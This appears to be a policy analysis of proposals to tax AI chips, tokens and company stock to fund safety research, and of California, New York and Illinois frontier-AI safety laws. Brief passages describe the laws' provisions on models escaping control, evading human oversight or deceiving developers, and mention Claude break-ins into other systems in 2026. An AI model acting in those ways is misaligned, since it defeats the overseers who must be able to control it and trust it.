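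Charging for chips that go abroad would close more of the gap. The Trump administration set a precedent by arranging a levy on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. The Tax Policy Center cites an estimate that the levy would bring in about $2 billion, and expects the companies and their buyers to find ways to avoid it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a general charge on exported chips might not survive in court. Faivre and Cen prefer coordination between countries, since a company gains nothing by moving to a place with the same tax. They add that a tax on the use of AI is harder to escape, because customers stay where they are if a company moves its data centre.

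### Keeping the money for research

Tax revenue goes into the general budget unless a law reserves it for a purpose, so the revenue from a chip tax might not go to safety research, as Jones's question assumes it would. There are also other proposed uses for such money. In August 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, outlined an excise tax on new data centres without naming a rate (Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space*). He would use the revenue to help workers who lose their jobs or suffer other economic harm from AI (w.media's *US Senate Committee On Finance proposes new taxes on data centers*, 2026).

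Earmarking the money, or reserving it by law, gives some protection. Faivre and Cen cite the Highway Trust Fund, which receives the federal fuel tax and is the main source of money for American highways. It has lasted since 1956, so an earmark can survive many changes of government. But Congress can change an earmark. In 1993 it raised the fuel tax by 4.3 cents a gallon but put the increase toward reducing the federal deficit until 1997, when the fund began to receive it. Congress has not raised the tax since 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly had to top up the fund from general revenue. A percentage tax on chips would at least keep pace with prices, unlike a fixed tax per gallon.

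Congress could also take the money back indirectly, by cutting what it already spends on the same research. This is a smaller problem for AI safety than for roads, because Congress spends so little on safety research now. If a chip tax raised $1 billion for safety and Congress cut all of the roughly $260 million a year that civilian agencies may spend on robustness and interpretability, the field would still gain about $740 million.

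Lobbying may be a greater danger than diversion. A chip tax would take money from a few rich companies to benefit the whole population, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies in that position have the motive and the means to shape the law. For example, CCIA wants the government to keep the existing import duty's exemption for data centres and extend it to those of 100 megawatts or less, which currently have to pay. A chip tax with the same exemption would leave out most of the chips that train frontier models and raise little for research.

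## Taxing AI use and AI company stock: two proposals in Congress

Two bills before Congress would raise money from AI companies without taxing the chips they buy. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax the use of AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders's would give the public half of the stock in large AI companies. Either could raise more money than AI safety research now receives, but neither reserves any for that research. The sponsors mainly want to protect workers and share AI's wealth.

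### Why a profit tax raises so little

The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a company without a profit owes nothing, however much it sells. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its costs jumped and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The loss was $567 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Q3 2026 Operating Loss Comes In at $567 Million* (2026). Taxable profit can differ from the profit in a company's accounts, but on these figures a profit tax would have raised nothing from that quarter, while a 3% tax on revenue would have raised $510 million.

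The loss can also reduce later tax bills, because US law lets a company subtract past losses from future profits, within limits. Once Anthropic is profitable, the $567 million could save it up to

21% × $567 million = $119 million.

This rule makes sense because it taxes only what a company gains, which is $2 billion if the company spends $10 billion this year to earn $12 billion later. But it also delays the revenue, and safety research needs money before AI becomes more dangerous.

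Profitable technology companies don't necessarily pay much tax either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to Ramzanali, who cites effective tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon. One of the breaks lets a company deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the year of purchase.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) points out that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI replaces many workers, the government could lose much of that revenue just as more people need help.

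### The token tax bill

Casar and two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in August. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. A token is the small unit of text or other data that a model reads and produces, and companies usually price the use of their models by the token. Each year a company would work out two amounts and pay whichever was larger:

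- 2% of the market value of the tokens that its models process;
- 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with affiliated companies.

Casar told The New York Times that the second measure stops companies from avoiding the tax by changing the definition of a token, according to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Because the second measure has a higher rate, the first matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its sales. For example, a company that sells $10 billion of AI services and provides another $10 billion worth to free users has tokens worth $20 billion. It owes $400 million under the first measure and $300 million under the second. For a company that charges most of its users, the tax is in effect 3% of revenue.

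These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise when it goes higher. According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs. The official rate, which excludes them, was 4.3% in early June (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*), so the tax would probably start at the lowest rates.

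The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company running the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

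All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. States, cities, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to create jobs in 17 areas, such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and paid family leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for job training.

### What a tax on use would raise

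The bill's starting rates are 2% and 3%, but a 5% surcharge on Anthropic's sales makes a simple example. If use did not change, it would raise

5% × $17 billion = $850 million

a quarter, or $3.4 billion a year. If use fell by a tenth and Anthropic's own prices stayed the same, its sales would drop to $15.3 billion, and the surcharge would raise

5% × $15.3 billion = $765 million.

Each quarter, the government would collect $85 million less than in the first case, and Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion in sales. A 5% surcharge would lead customers to cut their use by a tenth only if they were quite sensitive to price, so the tax revenue looks fairly secure at this rate.

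Some of the lost sales would have benefited both the customer and the company. Economists call this loss deadweight loss, and a rough estimate is half the tax rate times the lost sales:

½ × 5% × $1.7 billion = $43 million,

or about 6% of the revenue. This assumes that prices are close to the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic charges well above its costs, the true loss is larger because the company also loses its profit margin on those sales.

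At the bill's 3% rate, Anthropic alone would pay about $2 billion a year if all its sales were taxed. That amount would grow with sales, but not necessarily with how much people use AI. If the price of a token halved and use rose by half, a tax on the value of tokens would raise a quarter less.

### Counting tokens

Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already track tokens to bill their largest customers. But the developer does the counting and partly decides what counts as a token. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a sceptic who warned that "if you can’t identify the base of a tax, you’re in trouble."

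Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour token taxes but describe several ways developers could cheat. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one valid way, so a developer could report the lowest count. It could also secretly run a different model from the one it claims. Many models also produce reasoning that outsiders never see, which makes the total token count hard to check.

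Irwin and colleagues propose an audit with up to three stages, run by the cloud company whose computers the model uses:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the developer pays tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model.
3. If the second stage also fails, independent auditors examine how the model produces its output.

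In the second stage, a developer that reported 300 tokens per answer when similar models used 500 would pay tax on 500. This would remove the gain from under-reporting, but it would overcharge a developer whose model really was more efficient. Irwin and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how to do the first two stages reliably. A tax introduced now would need the third stage, which is hard to put into law because it could expose trade secrets.

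The cloud company may not be independent either. Google runs its own models on its own computers, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would give such a company the same duties as any other, but it would still benefit from a low count.

Casar's bill depends less on these audits than a pure token tax would. A company that hid half its tokens would still owe 3% of its revenue, and ordinary tax auditors know how to check revenue.

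### Consumers, businesses and timing

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the right tax depends on how far AI has replaced people. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption, including tokens consumers buy, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. If AI systems later ran companies by themselves and reinvested almost everything, there might be too little consumption or human income to tax, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulate. Korinek and Lockwood think taxing computing power now would be a mistake because it would discourage investment. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis.

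They would exempt businesses' purchases of AI, since a tax on those can build up as one company sells to another. If a software company pays tax on the AI it uses, it may charge a bank more for its software. The bank also pays tax on its own AI and passes both costs on to its customers. In TaxProf Blog's example of the exemption, a person who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but one who uses it to build an advertising campaign would not.

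Irwin and colleagues want the same exemption, but Casar's bill would tax sales to businesses too. The bill is partly meant to discourage employers from replacing workers with AI, and exempting them would largely defeat that purpose. Casar also prefers a tax on AI to a tax on profits because companies' use of AI would grow as it displaced workers, while their profits might be unrelated to AI.

The exemption could also eliminate most of the surcharge's revenue. If businesses accounted for four-fifths of Anthropic's sales, a 5% surcharge would raise $170 million a quarter with the exemption, compared with $850 million without it.

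### Half the stock for the public

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put half of each large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. It follows a proposal by law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend, as LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they argue that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

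The bill would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which would include Nvidia. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes the plan more narrowly, as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI business completely, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

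The company would pay in newly issued shares rather than cash. If it had 100 million shares, it would give the government another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so the tax is not strictly a one-time charge.

Because the tax is a fixed fraction of a company's shares, the government could collect it without knowing what the company was worth. It would need a valuation only to decide how much the fund could pay out. For companies that are not publicly traded, officials would use an appraisal or the price from the latest share sale.

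Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on payments to citizens and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. Half of that is $482.5 billion, so this one stake would allow a payout of

5% × $482.5 billion = $24 billion

a year, or about $71 for each American. The other companies would add to this. By comparison, Alaska's fund, which the state built from its oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

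But the fund would start with shares and no cash, and under the bill, payouts cannot require it to sell those shares. Unless the fund's managers chose to sell, the money would have to come from dividends. To supply $24 billion, Anthropic would have to pay out $48 billion a year, because private shareholders would get the other half. That is about 70% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company is making a loss. The stock tax would give the public a large claim on future profits, but citizens might wait years for a payment.

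### What the public's votes could do

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The President would appoint seven commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would choose as many company directors as its votes allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with shareholders' financial interests.

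The commission's votes and board seats could do more for safety than the money. With half the votes, the commission could not outvote all the other shareholders combined, but it could block decisions that needed a majority. Its directors could also press a company to delay a risky model, and they would see information that outside regulators might not.

However, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This rule is meant to protect competition, but it could prevent the commission from getting rival developers to slow down together. If the commission persuaded only one developer to be cautious, it might help that developer's competitors.

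### How much would go to safety research

Casar's bill guarantees no money for safety research. Its grants could create jobs in scientific research, among other areas, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, so a university might use one to hire safety researchers. The university would have to compete with schools, builders and care homes for the money. The bill also authorises $20 million a year for five years to study AI's effects on work. That is nearly twice CAISI's current budget, but it would not pay for tests of dangerous models.

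Sanders's bill does not guarantee any money for safety research either, and its list of uses does not include research. To guarantee that funding, Congress would have to change the bill or find the money elsewhere.

Either sponsor could include it without giving up much. At the third-quarter rate of sales, a 1.5% charge on Anthropic alone would raise $1 billion a year, half of what the company would owe under Casar's bill. That amount would be about 4% of the $24 billion payout from the public's stake in Anthropic, once the fund had the cash. The earmark would be as vulnerable to later changes as one in a chip tax.

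Casar's tax is also poorly timed for safety research. It rises with unemployment, which makes sense for a jobs programme, but a model can be dangerous before it puts many people out of work, and researchers need time to learn how to control it. A fixed share of the revenue, starting in the first year, would suit them better than a share that grew only after large job losses.

The bills have made little progress. As of the latest action listed in FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), Sanders's bill was still with the Senate Finance Committee. Casar's went to two House committees. Both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

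### What developers and voters say

Some AI companies support the general idea of sharing their wealth. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares. He also called for better data on job losses and for incentives to keep workers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported.

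Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) appeared at the same time. Huamani reports that it has different plans for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level. Basic income, public wealth funds and shared ownership are part of the plan for the last level. Amodei treats taxation and public safety as separate policy areas, and his suggested taxes would support incomes rather than safety research.

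These proposals commit Anthropic to little, since most of the taxes would come only after severe job losses and they include no rate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about whether they supported the bills. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots.

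Polls suggest that taxing AI is popular. Ramzanali cites one in which 64% of swing-state voters supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund support for workers. Political groups published both polls, and neither sample represents all American adults. The second poll also paired the tax with a popular use for the revenue. Support could differ for a tax that might raise the price of AI and pay for laboratory research.

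### Who would bear the cost

As with a chip tax, developers could pass some of the cost on to their customers. Who bears it in the end, known as the tax incidence, depends on whether buyers or sellers can more easily change what they do. In a competitive market, the share that customers bear is roughly

*S*/(*S* + *D*),

where *S* is the percentage by which companies increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases. During a shortage of computing power, *S* might be 0.5 and *D* 1.5. Customers would then bear a quarter of a 3% tax, so prices would rise by about 0.75%. Once companies could expand more easily, *S* might rise to 4.5, and customers would bear three-quarters of the tax. These numbers are invented, and a few dominant developers could behave differently from a competitive market.

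Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, warn that the cost of a token tax could spread across the economy, because many businesses use AI to make other things. Irwin and colleagues worry about people who can barely afford AI. At the bill's starting rate of 3%, the effect would be small. Even if customers bore the whole tax, a $20 subscription would cost 60 cents more.

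Higher prices would also serve one of Casar's aims by making it more expensive to replace workers with AI, but they would undermine his promise that AI companies will pay their fair share. The initial stock tax is harder to pass on to customers because it does not depend on how much a company sells. Existing shareholders, including employees who own shares, would bear it.

### Moving to models that escape the tax

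A business could avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Casar's bill would still tax the business if it used the model to cut workforce costs, but it is difficult to prove that it did. A company could run the model for a year, not replace people who left, and say it had needed fewer staff anyway. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating a register of advanced chips and adopting hardware that reports how companies use the chips, but both ideas need further research and would require close surveillance of private computers.

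Few companies would buy and maintain their own machines to avoid a 3% tax. More might do so if unemployment pushed the tax rate much higher, and that could reduce revenue and make AI less safe. A developer can monitor and block misuse of a model on its own servers, but usually can't when a customer runs a downloaded copy. Taxing all business use of open-weight models, whether or not anyone lost a job, would be easier to enforce than judging employers' motives, but it would burden small companies and researchers unless Congress exempted them.

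Existing companies would find it difficult to escape the stock tax by moving abroad, although new companies could still start there. Sanders's bill would generally treat a foreign company as American if it took over an American AI company but kept mostly the same owners, or kept its management and a significant part of its business in the United States.

### Whether innovation would slow

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that high taxes drive inventors and companies to other countries. Cheaper AI also spreads more widely, so a tax that keeps prices up could delay useful applications. They would tax only large companies, and only once AI was transforming the economy, but a tax introduced that late could not pay for safety research now.

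Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively, because AI taxes would do little about the federal debt, which they regard as the more certain danger. The Congressional Budget Office expects the debt to reach 175% of GDP by 2056. Their argument is strong against relying on an AI tax to balance the budget, but much weaker against using one to fund research that might cost $1 billion a year.

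Sanders's plan could discourage investment more than a 3% tax on sales would. The main reason is the rule on later share issues. Suppose that the public already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to finance a project. The fund also gets free shares, so it still owns half of everything. If the project is worth *V*, the original private owners are left with

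½ × ($100 billion + *V*) − $10 billion.

Their stake was worth $50 billion before, so they gain only if *V* is more than $20 billion. The project has to be worth twice its cost, and many useful projects would not be. The company could avoid the problem by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits, but a developer that loses money may depend on selling shares. Congress could fix this by exempting shares sold at full price, but the public's stake would then shrink as the company grew.

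Slower investment might reduce the risk from AI if it delayed dangerous models. But the stock tax would affect fundraising equally at a safety laboratory and a reckless competitor if both met the revenue threshold.

### A regulator that owns what it regulates

A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money when it restricted the company's products. If a safety rule cut Anthropic's $965 billion value by a tenth, the fund would lose about $48 billion, and the annual payout would fall by $2.4 billion. Politicians whose voters expected those payments might hesitate to support the rule, especially if it affected every developer.

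The government already has a smaller interest of this kind, because it collects 21% of taxable profits. With half the shares as well, it would have a claim on about 60% of each extra dollar of profit:

21% + ½ × 79% = 60.5%.

Sanders's bill has some protections against this conflict. The commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI, it would publish its votes, and its members could not own shares in the companies. Its goals include public safety but not maximum profit. The fund could not rescue a failing AI company, which should make the government less willing to treat any developer as too important to close.

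These rules govern the commission, but Congress would still write the safety laws and decide how to spend the payout. Korinek and Lockwood support public funds that invest in AI companies because the returns would grow if AI transformed the economy. A fund with smaller stakes and many other investments would lose less from a strict safety rule, but it would have fewer votes to influence the developers.

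## State laws that require safety plans, and New York's charge on developers

While Congress considers taxing AI, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Each developer decides what to promise in its plan. New York will also charge these developers for the office that oversees them. The charge will probably cost them very little, and it will do little for safety research because the law ties it to the cost of oversight.

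### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to adopt comprehensive safety and security protocols. He then asked a group of experts to design a different approach, which led to SB 53 in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes that a Biden executive order, since rescinded, used the same threshold, while the European Union's is a tenth as high. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

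The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far lower than the 5 billion deaths in Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe.

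Every large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company:

- decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies;
- reviews the risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
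- identifies and responds to safety incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

The framework must also cover recognised standards, internal governance and how it will be updated. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

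Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and death or injury caused by a loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

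This definition probably leaves out the Claude break-ins of 2026, because nobody has reported injuries from them, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no concealment. But a regulator would want to hear about a model breaking into other companies' systems, as an early warning.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but this section sets no fine for failing to do so.

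SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). These protections may matter more than the fines, because employees are often the only people who know that their company is ignoring its plan. The law also outlines a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

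### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 went further than California's law. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", JD Supra reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected to the bill's lack of "adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

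The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The ban was vague, but it would have limited the risk itself. The new version mostly follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York requires slightly more precision, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks only how it "approaches" them.

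New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. Like California, New York requires a report within 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

Large developers in both states must also send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A company may use a powerful model for its own research and coding long before the public sees it, so rules that apply only at release would not cover that period. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the regulator must approve the change. The summaries are confidential in both states.

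New York also requires a disclosure statement from each large developer, which California does not. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts, along with anyone who owns at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one. The developer must renew it at least every two years. A large developer cannot legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the oversight costs. The Act lists no safety grounds for rejecting a complete statement, although the requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

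A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will run the system. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office can write rules to implement the Act and add reporting or publication requirements. Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model. Requiring one would probably take a new law, since the additions the Act specifies all concern information.

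### How New York divides the charge

The Department of Financial Services must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the Act, including direct and indirect costs. The office's expenses therefore set the total, and the developers divide it among themselves. Each one pays

office's costs × developer's size ÷ combined size of all the developers.

The Act does not define size for this purpose, and the department does not appear to have published a formula. The definition could greatly affect how much individual companies pay. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's budget, and three developers have to pay. Developer A belongs to a conglomerate with $320 billion in revenue, of which $20 billion comes from AI. Developers B and C sell only AI and have revenue of $60 billion and $20 billion, respectively.

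| Basis for the shares | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total revenue | $9.6 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| AI revenue | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | $2.4 million |

If the charge were divided by total revenue, for example, A would pay 80% of the $12 million because it has 80% of the three companies' combined $400 billion. The state already divides some of the department's costs among insurers according to their premiums, so it may well choose some measure of revenue for developers too.

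None of these shares would be a serious burden. As a percentage of revenue, the largest is C's $4 million under equal shares, at 0.02%. Casar's token tax would take 150 times as much.

The charge does little to reward care. If an accident at C caused $3 million of extra work for the office, C would pay only $1 million of that under equal shares, and its two rivals would pay the rest. New York could fix this by billing a developer directly for the cost of investigating it, as long as the bill did not discourage companies from reporting incidents.

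The charge does not fund safety research either, unless the research is part of administering the Act. In November 2026 Hochul set up a centre whose researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, as CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported. The wording of the Act suggests that the centre will need other funding. But the legislature could widen the charge's purpose to include research. In this example, raising $1 billion a year for research would take 1% of the three companies' AI revenue.

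### What Illinois adds

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires large developers to hire an outside firm each year for an independent audit of their compliance. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, and New York dropped its auditor requirement during the final negotiations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

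The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and prevents local governments from regulating AI. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

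An audit could catch a company that publishes a good safety plan but doesn't follow it. California and New York rely mainly on the developer's own reports, employees who speak up and whatever their attorneys general discover. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again the following year.

### Developers write their own rules

All three laws require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company reduces catastrophic risk, but none of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes particular safeguards. A plan with weak safeguards might therefore comply, though one that omits safeguards would not.

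Suppose two developers test how much their models help beginners with a dangerous biology task. The first promises to add safeguards if beginners' success rate rises by 10 percentage points, and the second if it rises by 20. Both models raise it by 15 points, and both companies release them without safeguards. Only the first has broken its own plan and can face a fine, even though the danger is the same. An Illinois auditor would reach the same conclusion, because the audit compares each company with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes.

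The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or use vaguer language. A developer can also relax its plan before releasing a model, as long as it follows any procedure the plan sets for changes and publishes a justification within 30 days. Because rivals can choose different safeguards, the laws do little about the race between developers.

The main defence of this approach is that nobody yet knows which safeguards the law should require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Requiring a published plan is a compromise between acting early and waiting. It lets researchers compare companies' methods, and a legislature could later turn the best of them into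 a minimum standard for all companies.

Required publication also makes it harder for developers to abandon their safety plans. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, as New York's legislature acknowledged, but they could drop them without legal penalty. Now a developer that doesn't follow its plan may face a fine, and it cannot lawfully make materially misleading statements about following it. The RAISE Act does not let victims sue for violations, but it leaves their other legal rights intact, so a court hearing an ordinary negligence claim might still treat a developer's failure to follow its plan as evidence of carelessness.

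These gains depend on plans that are specific enough for a violation to be clear. The states could make the laws more effective by requiring every plan to state measurable thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but the public could see which company had chosen the most permissive ones. The European Union goes further and requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risk itself.

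### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so neither state has been able to enforce them. California's law has applied since January 2026 but has not led to a well-known penalty case. The state's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, but it will combine and anonymise the information, so the public may not learn which developers had incidents.

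New York is preparing to enforce its law. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James has chosen someone to lead the unit and is still hiring the rest of the staff. Both DIGIT and the unit will need people who can judge developers' risk assessments, and the developers can offer them much higher salaries.

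### Capable models below the thresholds

The laws may not apply to some of the models that matter most. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. On a plain reading, such a model is not a "frontier model", so its developer does not have to apply the framework to it or publish a transparency report, even if the company has trained larger models that qualify. A developer may do both anyway, but the model's safety then again depends partly on a voluntary promise.

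Better training methods will make this problem worse. If, for example, developers each year needed a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. An equally capable model would fall below the state threshold within a year and get close to the European one within two. A developer could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the definitions do not clearly count the large model's compute towards the small one's total.

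Compute still has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it against records of the chips used. A test of dangerous abilities is closer to what lawmakers are trying to measure, but it can't be run until the model exists, and companies could argue over which test to use.

SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how easily developers can predict whether the law will cover them and how easily outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions. One sensible option is to keep the compute test for deciding which companies the law covers, but apply the framework to every highly capable model those companies build. That would close the gap for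 Anthropic and similar developers, though not for a new company that never trained a larger model.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model while selling almost nothing. It would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or have to pay New York's charge. The threshold is meant to spare small companies, and exempting most of them poses little risk. But California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover well-funded start-ups while still exempting small ones.

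### Different rules in different states

Developers now face three sets of state rules, and more may follow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. A White House official told Newsday that such a patchwork would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Supporters of federal preemption also make this argument.

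The objection is stronger for AI regulation in general than for these laws. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year, but only about a dozen, in nine states, concerned AI safety in this sense, while 320 were about deepfakes. A developer can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that these states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models there as well as everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers could afford to avoid them.

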